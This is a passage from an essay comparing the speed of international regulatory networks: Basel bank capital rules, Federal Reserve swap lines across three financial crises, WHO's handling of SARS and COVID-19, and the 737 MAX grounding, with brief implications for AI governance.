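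The biggest gap is the United States. In 2023 US regulators proposed a version that the Federal Reserve expected to raise capital requirements by 16% for the banks affected, and banks campaigned hard against it. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9% (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new set (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026), with no compliance date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

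The European Union has had most of the package in force for some time (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*, 2026), so banks operating on both sides of the Atlantic must currently follow different versions of a common standard.

### Who gains from delay

Delay has different consequences for an emergency loan than for a capital rule. In November 1964, delaying the loan would have hurt both Britain and the United States, and a mistaken loan would have ended within months anyway.

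Some parties gain by delaying a capital rule. Suppose a rule raises the capital behind a $100 company loan from $6 to $8. The bank must replace $2 of borrowing, which costs it 4% a year, with $2 of shareholders' money, on which investors want 10%. The loan then costs the bank an extra 12 cents a year. A bank with $1 trillion of such loans therefore saves $1.2 billion for each year the rule is delayed. Until foreign supervisors adopt the rule too, the banks they oversee can undercut this one. Many economists think these figures overstate the cost, because investors should accept a lower return from a safer bank. But banks lobby based on the costs they expect, and their national supervisors hear from them constantly.

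This also helps explain why the US–British deal of 1987 had such an effect. Until then, a country with weakly capitalised banks lost little by drawing out the talks. Afterwards, it risked facing a standard in New York and London that it had not helped write.

Some of the slowness came from consulting widely, which was sensible because a capital rule stays in place for many years and banks reorganise their business around it. But the Committee consulted for almost six years on Basel II and still had to rebuild the framework soon afterwards.

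### Did shared expertise help?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known argument for why experts should find it easier to agree. He described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to these networks for advice when they are unsure what is going on. If the experts in different countries already agree, their governments' policies should converge.

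Part of the Basel record fits this well. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, found that the governors pressed the Committee hard on capital from 1984 but needed its members to write the reports. The Committee took the idea of weighting assets by risk from earlier work by national supervisors and European committees, and several people sat on two or three of these groups at once. Shared expertise probably explains why Basel I took the form it did.

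It is much worse at explaining the timing or the final number. The members were also less alike than the theory suggests. Drach traced the careers of 50 of the 127 people who attended between 1975 and 1987. About half of the members worked on bank supervision and half on foreign exchange, and fewer than half of the 50 had much international experience. (His sample leans towards people who became prominent, and it includes almost no Japanese members.)

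Basel II took longer to negotiate than Basel I, although the supervisors had by then worked together for decades. This weakens one possible defense of Haas, that bank supervision was barely an international profession in 1975 and the community needed until 1988 to form. If that explained the early delay, the later agreements should have come faster.

Experts who agree can still be wrong. Supervisors broadly accepted banks' own models as a good guide to risk, but during the financial crisis many people lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported. The 2017 reforms limited how far models could lower a bank's capital requirement.

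### Slaughter, Verdier and the reply

Slaughter put more weight on authority. She pictured a world order in which national institutions, rather than unitary states, are the main actors. The regulators in her networks already have legal powers at home, so they should be able to carry out an agreement themselves, and the usual domestic institutions can hold them to account.

Basel I is good evidence for her argument. The Committee had no power to bind anyone, yet nearly every country with internationally active banks adopted its standard. The European Community, by comparison, was trying to write banking law through formal legislation at the same time. The European Commission drafted a sweeping directive in 1972, but lowered its ambitions after Britain joined. The directive member states adopted in 1977 contained no minimum capital ratio. When the Community finally adopted one in 1989, it mostly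 copied Basel I.

In Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that domestic accountability has the opposite effect from the one Slaughter claims. It ties regulators to interests at home, so they raise their national banks' concerns in negotiations. A trade negotiator can concede on farming to gain on steel, but bank supervisors have authority only over banks, so they have nothing else to offer a country that would lose from a rule. They either weaken the standard until everyone can accept it or let powerful states impose one. Later, banks press for softer treatment at home, and the network can do little to stop it.

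Basel I followed almost every step of this pattern. The capital target fell, the definition of capital was loosened to suit national practices, and two powerful states pressed the others to move faster. Verdier adds that capital levels rose in the early 1990s, but that banks then gradually won looser treatment from their supervisors. In his view, banking interests essentially drove Basel II.

David Zaring, a legal scholar who defends networks, answered in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He asked whether networks fail any more often than the alternatives. Grand bargains such as the Law of the Sea Convention sign up many countries, but he thought they were often inactive afterwards. He also saw nothing second-rate about coordination that benefits everyone, since mutual benefit is why people sign contracts. The European directives support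 his first point, at least for banking in the 1970s.

Verdier accepted that coordination is valuable. But in his *Response to D. Zaring* (Opinio Juris, 2009), he said that supposedly technical subjects are full of disputes about who should bear the burden, and that the useful question is which kind of institution suits which problem. He had chosen networks with a good reputation to make the test harder for his own theory.

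In *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, Verdier (2013) judged that financial regulators had largely succeeded at helping each other with supervision and enforcement, and at removing differences in rules that hindered international business. In his view, they had done badly at raising standards against strong domestic resistance, at keeping capital requirements high, and at handling the failure of international banks, when each country often seized whatever assets it could for its own creditors. He called Basel I a major exception, though one that weakened over time.

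Verdier's theory explains Basel III less well. Since 2012 the Committee has regularly reported which members are late in adopting the standard and reviewed whether their rules match it. Many countries tightened their rules during the first round of reviews. So a network can monitor its members to some extent, even if it can't force them to comply. The large increase in capital requirements after 2008 also went against what banks wanted, although Verdier expects such exceptions to follow a crisis and then fade.

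### A narrower claim

In April 2009, Zaring conceded that the Basel Committee and its fellow networks of regulators had made almost no response to the financial crisis, and that the G20 had led what regulatory response there was. Yet in September 2008, several of the central banks represented on the Committee had needed only three days to announce joint dollar lending. They had the same professional culture and meeting place for both tasks, so regular meetings and shared norms can't be enough to make officials act quickly.

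The record supports a narrower claim, that technocratic networks are quick to take actions already within their members' powers and slow to create new obligations. Even when members have the legal power to create an obligation, using it can be slow. US regulators have long been able to write capital rules without a new act of Congress, but they have to publish a proposal, invite comments and then vote, which gives banks months or years to fight the rule. The power to make rules is therefore a poor substitute for the power to act at once, and proposals to copy financial regulation for AI need to specify which power they would give regulators.

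## 2007 to 2023: dollar swap lines in three financial crises

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held American mortgage securities. Lenders grew fearful, and European banks soon had trouble borrowing dollars. The Federal Reserve could legally have lent dollars to other central banks that week, but it did not approve its first swap line until 6 December, 119 days later. After Lehman failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve took three days to bring in three more central banks and raise the total limit by $180 billion. The legal powers and most of the people were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference in speed.

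### Four months for the first two lines

The dollar shortage was also causing trouble in New York. According to Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*, European banks bid for dollars early in the American trading day. This pushed up the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve was trying to hold steady, and the rate dropped again in the afternoon once the Europeans had gone home. (All three were American officials during the crisis, and Nathan Sheets ran the Federal Reserve's international finance division, so theirs is an insider's account.)

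On 18 September 2007, Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) about a plan he had discussed with Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the ECB. They would auction dollars on both sides of the Atlantic at once, with a swap supplying the ECB's share. The FOMC approved much the same plan in December, giving the ECB a line of $20 billion and, within days, the Swiss National Bank one of $4 billion. Coming up with the idea took at most forty days, and getting everyone to accept it took another seventy-nine.

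Sahasrabuddhe's evidence suggests that the later discussions inside each central bank took eleven weeks because important people at both the Federal Reserve and the ECB were reluctant to use swaps at all. She describes these discussions as essentially a formality, because the leaders had already agreed, but it's hard to see why a formality would take that long. The ECB preferred to treat the problem as American. When it did join, it passed all the interest it earned on the dollars back to the Federal Reserve, to show that it was merely helping.

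In Washington, some officials thought that foreign central banks should sell their own dollar reserves first, since reserves exist for emergencies. Others feared that easy access to dollars would make foreign central banks careless, or that markets would take a new facility as a sign of panic. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, thought that emergency lending rewarded banks for taking excessive risks. The Bank of England had no swap line until after Lehman failed.

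King and Bernanke disagreed even though both had started out as academic economists and had shared an office suite at MIT in the 1980s, so shared training does not reliably produce agreement.

In 2001, King and Roger Ferguson, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, had arranged the same kind of dollar swap by 13 September, two days after the terrorist attacks. The ECB also got a line, and the lines closed after a month. Nobody blamed the banks for the disruption, and it was clearly temporary. In 2007, people disagreed about whether banks had caused their own problems and whether those problems would pass.

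### After Lehman

On Tuesday 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, banks were paying 6.44% to borrow dollars overnight in London, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008*. The Federal Reserve's target for overnight loans in New York was 2%. That day the FOMC voted unanimously to give a three-member subcommittee authority until the end of January to enlarge the swap lines or open new ones, according to its minutes. Bernanke had asked for this authority to have his "own bazooka". The first big expansion of the swap lines came two days later.

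| Date in 2008 | Change | Total limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before Lehman failed | ECB $55 billion, Switzerland $12 billion | $67 billion |
| 18 September | Larger lines for both, new ones for Japan, Britain and Canada | $247 billion |
| 24 September | New lines for Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark | $277 billion |
| 26 September | Larger lines for the ECB and Switzerland | $290 billion |
| 29 September | Larger lines for all nine central banks | $620 billion |
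| 13–14 October | No limit for the ECB, Switzerland, Britain and Japan | None overall |
| 28–29 October | New lines for New Zealand ($15 billion) and for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore ($30 billion each) | None overall |

Sheets and colleagues recall two serious arguments in the FOMC, one about the first lines in December 2007 and one about lines for emerging economies in October 2008. The expansions in between caused little debate, though they involved far more money. By then the officials had a working contract and only had to put in new names and larger amounts. They were also much more frightened. Both the contract and the fear must have helped, but the record doesn't show how much each mattered.

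Removing the limits on the swap lines gave banks less reason to rush for dollars. Suppose banks want $100 billion and a central bank auctions $40 billion. Each bank has reason to bid high and to ask for more than it needs, in case it misses out next time. If the central bank instead offers any amount at a fixed interest rate to any bank with good collateral, no bank gains by hurrying. The Federal Reserve kept the right to approve each drawing, so even an unlimited line did not oblige it to lend.

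Borrowing rose from $62 billion in mid-September to $500 billion at the end of October, and peaked in December at more than $580 billion. The ECB had borrowed over half of that. Borrowing fell almost as fast in the first half of 2009, and the central banks repaid everything with interest.

### The joint interest rate cut of 8 October

The same governors also cut interest rates together. This was a reversal for the ECB, which had raised its rate in July 2008 out of concern about inflation. In mid-September Trichet was still describing the slowdown as temporary. On 2 October he said the ECB had begun to consider a cut.

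Lanman (2008), reporting for Bloomberg, reconstructed what followed. Bernanke phoned Trichet and King over the weekend of 4 and 5 October. At 6 a.m. New York time on Tuesday the 7th, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Mark Carney of the Bank of Canada joined them on a call, and the five edited a joint statement that the Federal Reserve had drafted. The FOMC met by video at 5:30 that afternoon. Bernanke skipped the usual discussion of regional economies, and the committee voted unanimously.

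The central banks announced the cut at 7 a.m. in Washington on Wednesday, which was noon in London. The United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland cut interest rates by half a percentage point. China separately cut its rate by 0.27 points. Japan's rate was already very low, so its central bank expressed "strong support" but did not change it, according to *Rate cut not meant for financial markets, central banks say*.

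It had taken four days from the first call. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, heard the news from King at 11:41 a.m., according to *The biggest bet in the world* (Stewart, Elliott and colleagues, 2008). His government had some warning, because a Treasury representative sat in on the Bank of England's meeting.

That meeting was also less rushed than it looks. According to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Special Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 8 October 2008* (2008), the rate-setting committee was already due to meet that day, and markets expected a cut of half a point. The committee would normally have announced its decision on the 9th, so King was asking members to make the expected cut a day early and together with other central banks.

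The cut did little to calm investors, and Sahasrabuddhe judges its effect on markets modest at best. The Bank of England's committee had not expected much more, noting that lower interest rates could not solve the problems in financial markets and that banks needed much more capital. That capital would have to come from taxpayers, so governments had to provide it.

### What governments managed in the same weeks

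On 20 September the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to spend on troubled assets. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September. In the nine days between the request and the vote, the Federal Reserve raised the limit on its swap lines from $247 billion to $620 billion. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, but PBS (2008) reported that it did little to reassure investors. The Treasury then decided to put much of the money directly into banks as capital. It made the first payments on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman failed.

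Even so, thirteen days is quick for a law committing about 5% of a year's national income, especially one that many voters hated.

European leaders went from disagreement to a shared approach in about a week. On 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and Britain met in Paris and failed to agree on a common rescue fund. On the 8th Britain announced its own plan to buy shares in its banks and guarantee their new borrowing. Brown explained it that day to the French, German and Italian leaders and the president of the European Commission, according to The Independent's *Brown calls on world to follow Britain*. The finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed on a five-point plan on the 10th. On the 12th the leaders of the euro area met in Paris and adopted much the same approach as Britain. Several governments announced the amounts they would commit on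 the 13th, and the German parliament passed its rescue law on the 17th.

So the leaders took eight days to go from failure to agreement, and Germany took five more to pass the plan into law. The week's collapse in share prices certainly made agreement more urgent, but the proposal had also changed. A common fund would have made German taxpayers liable for other countries' banks, whereas the plan of 12 October left each government to rescue its own banks, using an approach Britain had already worked out. The swap lines were easy to extend for similar reasons, since the officials had a template, made separate commitments and had no shared cost to divide, and leaders were nearly as quick when they faced a problem like that.

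### Barclays and Lehman

Officials also failed to reach agreement at times, and one of the most expensive failures came the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy. Barclays, a British bank, was negotiating to buy most of Lehman. Lehman's trading partners would have stopped dealing with it on Monday morning unless somebody guaranteed its trades until the purchase was complete. British listing rules required Barclays's shareholders to approve such a guarantee in advance, and arranging a vote takes weeks. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, would not waive the rule, and the Federal Reserve would not give the guarantee in Barclays's place.

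American officials later complained that the British had blocked the deal at the last minute. The British replied that they had raised the problem earlier in the weekend. Regulators and finance ministers on both sides were telephoning each other, but they had to decide whether Barclays's shareholders, British taxpayers or the Federal Reserve would pay if Lehman's trades went bad in the meantime. Nobody was willing to take on that risk on a Sunday. Four days later the Federal Reserve gave the Bank of England a $40 billion swap line.

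### Who got dollars and who didn't

The Federal Reserve gave swap lines to fourteen central banks between 2007 and 2010. Sahasrabuddhe lists seven countries whose requests it refused: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. *This Time It's Personal*, an earlier paper (Sahasrabuddhe 2022), also includes Hungary and Russia. The full number of refusals is uncertain because the Federal Reserve blacked out some names when it published the transcript of its October meeting.

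Researchers disagree about the deciding factor. Sahasrabuddhe stresses personal trust. Her interviewees said the strongest relationships formed at the private dinners during the Basel meetings, and Trichet described the leading governors as a "collective brain". Paul Tucker of the Bank of England and Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, discussed the idea of joint action while walking to a dinner in South Africa.

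According to Sahasrabuddhe, the political scientists Lawrence Broz and Daniel McDowell put more weight on American interests. On this view, the Federal Reserve helped where American banks had lent heavily, because trouble there would spread to the United States. She accepts that this exposure predicts many of the Fed's choices, but thinks it leaves several unexplained. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, credits the whole system of global economic governance, including the IMF, the G20 and the central banks.

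In October 2008, the Federal Reserve's staff wanted swap lines to go to economies that were large or financially important, that had sound policies, and that a line could help. A cruder rule would be to lend to any advanced economy, any economy of about $1 trillion, and any major financial centre. This rule correctly sorts nineteen of the twenty-one applicants in Sahasrabuddhe's list of lines and refusals. It fails on India and Iceland, and would also fail on Russia if Russia belongs on the list.

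That's a good score, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials presented the trillion-dollar threshold together with the countries they were recommending, and three of those countries were close to it. Sheets admitted to the FOMC that any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. The hard cases therefore deserve a closer look.

Mexico provides the best evidence that trust mattered. It didn't yet have a dollar shortage, it already had a $3 billion line under a North American agreement, and most of its large banks belonged to foreign groups, some of which could get dollars through the ECB. Guillermo Ortiz, its central bank governor, wanted a Federal Reserve line mainly to boost confidence, and he told the Americans that he would use Mexico's own reserves first. He knew Sheets and other officials well. When Sahasrabuddhe asked a former FOMC official why the Federal Reserve had spared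 Mexico a trip to the IMF, the official replied, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

But at the October meeting Richard Fisher, who ran the Dallas Fed, began his case for Mexico with national security and the two countries' economic ties, and only then praised its central bank governor. Citigroup, an American bank, owned one of Mexico's largest banks. Leaving out a neighbor while helping Brazil and South Korea would also have been strange.

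India's exclusion is harder to explain by economic importance. Its economy was worth more than $1 trillion, and American banks had more at stake there than in several countries that got lines. Sheets told the FOMC that India had the next best claim, but that its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. Sahasrabuddhe points instead to India's central bank governor, Duvvuri Subbarao, who had come from the finance ministry and had no close relationship with Bernanke. But Subbarao had only taken office that September and had had little time to form one, so his case can't show much about what a close relationship would have achieved.

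She adds that India got dollars from Japan because Subbarao and Shirakawa trusted each other. However, Japan and India had signed a $3 billion arrangement in June 2008, before Subbarao became governor. Good relations with his predecessor may have helped.

In Iceland's case the explanations are almost impossible to separate. Iceland asked for a swap line of $1–2 billion, but its banks owed about $170 billion, and the Federal Reserve's staff concluded that such a small line could not stop a loss of confidence on that scale. Iceland's central bank governor, Davíð Oddsson, a former prime minister, was also losing the trust of other European central bankers. Stefan Ingves of Sweden's central bank complained that Iceland had signed an agreement requiring banking reform and "delivered nothing", and Trichet was furious to learn that Icelandic banks had been quietly raising money from the ECB. They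 distrusted Oddsson largely because of what was happening in his country's banks, so a more popular governor with the same banks would probably also have been refused.

New Zealand fits neither theory well. Sahasrabuddhe uses it against the exposure argument because American banks had very little at stake there, but she offers no evidence of a special friendship either. The FOMC approved a $15 billion line (she gives the figure as $25 billion) without discussion. Nobody saw a reason to object, since New Zealand was a rich country with sound policies, Australia already had a line, and Australian groups owned New Zealand's main banks.

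The terms of the lines also count against trust as the main explanation. Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore could draw only $5 billion at a time, and each drawing needed the subcommittee's approval. If one of them defaulted, the Federal Reserve could seize other assets that country held in New York. New Zealand faced none of these conditions. Bernanke had also checked the choice of countries with the treasury secretary and the secretary of state, so the programme's most contested decision involved a foreign ministry, at least as an adviser.

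The evidence supports Drezner's argument more strongly on speed than on results. When the IMF learned that the Federal Reserve was preparing lines for emerging economies, it created its own fast-lending facility. Sheets told the FOMC that a week earlier he would have thought this impossible. But no country borrowed from the facility, partly because going to the IMF looked like an admission of weakness. Drezner and Sahasrabuddhe also disagree partly about labels. Drezner counts central banks as part of the system that worked, and the dinners that impress Sahasrabuddhe took place at the BIS, which has been part of that system since 1930.

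### How far to believe the participants

Sahasrabuddhe received ethics clearance for her interviews in October 2018, ten years after the events, and many of her interviewees spoke anonymously. Their memories are valuable for establishing who called whom, which nobody wrote down, but less valuable for explaining why decisions were made. One former staff member told her they had no idea why Brazil had got a line. There is a reason in the October 2008 transcript, where Fisher called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot" but pointed out that it produced 40% of the output of most of Latin America.

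The transcript is also imperfect evidence, because FOMC members know that the public will eventually read their words and would naturally talk about trade and spillovers rather than social ties. Sheets and colleagues were participants as well. Sheets recommended the Mexican line and wrote up the criteria for it. He explains the choice by economics, but his colleagues say he was a friend of Ortiz and attribute the choice partly to that friendship.

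Sahasrabuddhe's strongest evidence was recorded at the time. The swap lines closed on 1 February 2010. That spring, fears about Greek government debt spread through Europe, and on Sunday 9 May Bernanke told the FOMC that Trichet had telephoned the day before with "a personal appeal" to reopen them. King and Shirakawa had called that morning. The Federal Reserve announced the new lines the same evening. Shirakawa told Sahasrabuddhe that the European crisis was not affecting Japan, so he had no dollar shortage to point to and his friendship with Bernanke was useful.

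Trust probably explains how soon central bankers talked and how frankly, and it may have decided a close case such as Mexico. American interests and the similarity between rich countries explain more about who got the money. In May 2010 the governors were also reviving a contract that had lapsed only three months earlier, after everyone had repaid.

### What permanent lines changed

In November 2009, Sheets had proposed keeping some lines open. He was worried about having to go from zero lines to four in a future crisis, not about expanding from four to fourteen, because in ten years "the folks in New York who did all the work" might have moved on, and their successors would have to work everything out from scratch. His reasoning suggests that the speed came more from staff experience than from friendship.

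The FOMC couldn't agree on which countries to include and made no decision. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed and Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed wanted a longer list because they feared that leaving out countries such as South Korea would mark them as second-class. In October 2013, after a short discussion, the committee unanimously made the lines permanent for the ECB, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. Sheets had also wanted to include Mexico, but by then he and Ortiz had left their posts, and Fisher could only ask his colleagues to tell the Mexicans before anyone else. Sahasrabuddhe can reasonably cite this as evidence for her argument.

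The permanent lines got their first severe test in March 2020. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on the 11th, as companies and investors everywhere were scrambling for dollars. On Sunday the 15th, the six central banks cut the price of borrowing through the lines by a quarter of a percentage point and added 84-day loans to the existing one-week loans. On the 18th, the ECB lent banks more than $100 billion. The contracts and accounts were already in place, and staff had been running dollar auctions every week.

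On 19 March 2020 the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines, totalling $450 billion, for the central banks of Australia, Brazil, Denmark, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. Together with the banks that already had standing lines, these nine made up the full list of recipients from 2008. In 2009 Sheets had doubted that anyone would feel bound by that list after eight or ten years.

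By March 2020, Bernanke, Trichet, Shirakawa, King and Ortiz had all left their posts. Of the fourteen governors whose central banks received lines in 2008, only Ingves still held the same job. This turnover is awkward for a theory based on personal ties. The Bank of England even changed governors the morning after the 15 March announcement, without interrupting the flow of dollars. The choices made in 2008 may have reflected friendships, but by 2020 they had become precedents that officials could follow without knowing each other well.

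On 31 March 2020 the Federal Reserve also offered partial help to central banks without swap lines, announcing that those with accounts in New York could borrow dollars against US Treasury bonds. Rosengren and a colleague had suggested something similar in October 2008, but Bernanke wanted to announce the new swap lines the next day, and a change would have meant renegotiating them from the beginning. Loans against Treasury bonds depend much less on trust than swap lines do, because the bonds secure them, but they are little use to a country that owns few of them.

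The decision in March 2023 was smaller still, because the central banks only had to agree on how often to hold dollar auctions. Silicon Valley Bank, a large American lender, failed on the 10th, and on Sunday the 19th the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse. Within hours the Federal Reserve and its five permanent partners announced that they would move their dollar auctions from weekly to daily, starting on Monday. Banks borrowed less than $1 billion, and the announcement was probably meant mainly to reassure them.

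## 2003 to 2020: health, aviation and cyber officials in emergencies

Like central bankers, officials in health, aviation and cybersecurity know their foreign counterparts and have similar training, but most of their agencies can't create money in an emergency. Their record therefore helps to show whether central bankers' speed carries over to other fields. In four emergencies between 2003 and 2020, these officials sometimes acted within hours. The response to COVID-19 was the worst of the four, although it was covered by the most detailed international agreement.

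### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral pneumonia that first appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, nearly detected it early. That month, a Canadian computer system that scans the news picked up reports of an influenza outbreak in China, and WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it on 5 and 11 December. They replied that 22 of 23 virus samples were influenza B and that case numbers were normal for the season, according to *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004) by Heymann and Rodier, who both worked for WHO. The reply may well have been accurate, because WHO had asked about influenza and Guangdong seems to have had outbreaks of both influenza and SARS at the time.

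China reported 305 cases of an unexplained pneumonia on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known case. Ten days later a sick doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least twelve people, and the disease spread from there to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, reported strange cases there to his regional office. WHO issued a global alert twelve days later, on 12 March.

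At 2 a.m. Geneva time on 15 March, Singapore warned WHO that a doctor with symptoms was on his way home from New York. WHO identified his flight, and German authorities isolated him when it stopped in Frankfurt. Later that morning WHO issued emergency travel advice, and over the weekend its staff telephoned eleven leading laboratories, which all agreed to look for the cause together.

Because the laboratories were competing for discoveries, they could use each other's data only for the joint project and needed a laboratory's consent to pass on its results. They posted pictures, test recipes and results on a secure website and spoke by telephone every day.

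This helped the laboratories drop a wrong answer quickly. On 18 and 19 March, several thought they were seeing a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes the measles virus. A Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered one of these viruses sent a car to Frankfurt overnight for samples, and by 21 March it had found no trace of that virus in them. The same day, the University of Hong Kong reported that it had grown a virus from two patients. By 23 March, six days after the network's first reports, an American laboratory had identified a new coronavirus.

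Proving that the coronavirus caused the disease took longer, because some patients also carried the Rotterdam virus. Dutch scientists infected monkeys with either virus or both. The coronavirus alone produced the full disease, the Rotterdam virus caused only a runny nose, and the two together were no worse than the coronavirus. The network announced the result on 16 April, 32 days after WHO began calling the laboratories.

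The laboratories in WHO's SARS network could copy the influenza network that WHO had run since 1947. They also didn't need a minister's permission to run a test and post the result. But identifying the virus probably contributed little to stopping the first outbreaks. Vietnam ended local transmission on 28 April, and the antibody tests available that spring worked reliably only ten to twenty days after infection. Hospitals and health departments contained SARS mostly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

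The main delay came from China. WHO could not compel access, and it got permission to visit Guangdong only on 2 April, fifty days after the official report. In mid-April its team in Beijing thought the city might have 200 cases while the official count was 37, and a few days later the authorities disclosed 339 more, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

WHO also had no clear legal power to issue its alerts. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting disease, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO issued them anyway, and in May health ministers endorsed how its outbreak network had worked. So officials can sometimes act quickly without explicit authority, at least when they are giving advice and governments are frightened enough to want it.

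### COVID-19

Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. A country must now assess an urgent health event within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify WHO within another 24. WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites these deadlines as a precedent for AI because they make countries share a warning while they are still uncertain.

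In the first week of the COVID-19 outbreak the new system did fairly well. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, from an email sent by Taiwan's disease control agency, an automated scan of the news, and a public bulletin from Wuhan that WHO's Beijing office noticed. WHO asked China for information the next day and alerted all governments on 5 January. In 2003 the global alert came 29 days after China's first official report.

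WHO then had trouble getting details. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole virus by 2 January, but no sequence became public until the 11th. According to an Associated Press investigation, carried in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, health officials released the sequence only after a Chinese laboratory had published it without waiting for them. It also reported that China then took at least two more weeks to give WHO the case details it needed. In a recording of an internal meeting, a WHO official complained of getting information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", China's state broadcaster.

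In public, WHO kept thanking China for sharing the sequence "immediately", as the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) recounts. The tactic was understandable, since WHO could not enter Wuhan without an invitation, but it gave other governments a false picture of how much WHO knew.

The emergency committee first met on 22 January and disagreed about whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again the next day, when Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and still could not agree. WHO (2020) reported that several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the alarm. The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert.

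By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and there were 83 cases in 18 other countries (WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020)). The committee now recommended declaring an emergency, and the director-general did so that day.

The split caused the best-known delay, but a longer one followed. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the report of an independent panel that reviewed the response, judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. If so, the committee delayed the declaration by eight days. Most governments then did little through February, which the panel called "a lost month", until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, another 41 days later.

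A declaration doesn't require governments to do much, and this one came with advice against restrictions on travel and trade. The director-general could declare an emergency on his own authority, but only governments could close schools, pay people to stay at home or quarantine travellers. The panel, which acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, thought that many governments failed to grasp the threat and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. Some countries that had suffered from SARS acted much earlier, which suggests that experience at home mattered more than the international declaration.

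Governments also competed for supplies, and 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods by April 2020. A country that exports masks has fewer for its own nurses, whereas the Federal Reserve can lend dollars abroad without running out of them.

The reforms since then have mostly left these weaknesses in place. *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021), a review of the panel's chronology, found countries' obligations under the Regulations too imprecise. In June 2024 governments agreed to add a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing alarm (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*), whereas the committee had wanted a level below it. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025 and gave WHO no new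 powers, as the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, pointed out. The United States had started the process, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), but it rejected the result.

Governments also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but postponed a central part, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits from them. They were still negotiating that part in July 2026 (WHO, 2026) and planned another round for 2–13 November (WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group*, 2026). The committee system still works much as before, and in November 2026 WHO used it to update its advice on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (WHO, 2026).

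### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189.

Aviation regulators are about as close to a single profession as officials in different countries get. They work to common international standards and usually rely on the regulator that first certified an aircraft. For a Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was among the last to act.

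- China told its airlines on Monday morning to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m., about 28 hours after the crash.
- The European Union's aviation agency suspended flights from Tuesday evening, after about 61 hours. Britain, Germany and several other European countries had already acted on their own earlier that day.
- The United States grounded the plane on Wednesday afternoon, after about 85 hours. President Donald Trump announced the order.

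The FAA had been in contact with other regulators since the start. On Monday it told them it still considered the MAX airworthy, and on Tuesday evening it said its review gave no basis for grounding the plane.

Nobody had yet read the flight recorders, which reached investigators in Paris only on Thursday. China's regulator grounded the model because both planes were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA wanted evidence that linked the two crashes, and said it got this on Wednesday from refined satellite tracking of the flight and a piece of wreckage. Canada, which grounded the model a few hours before the United States, also cited the satellite data. Until then the regulators had mostly the same facts and the same kind of training, but they disagreed about what to do when they didn't know whether a plane was safe.

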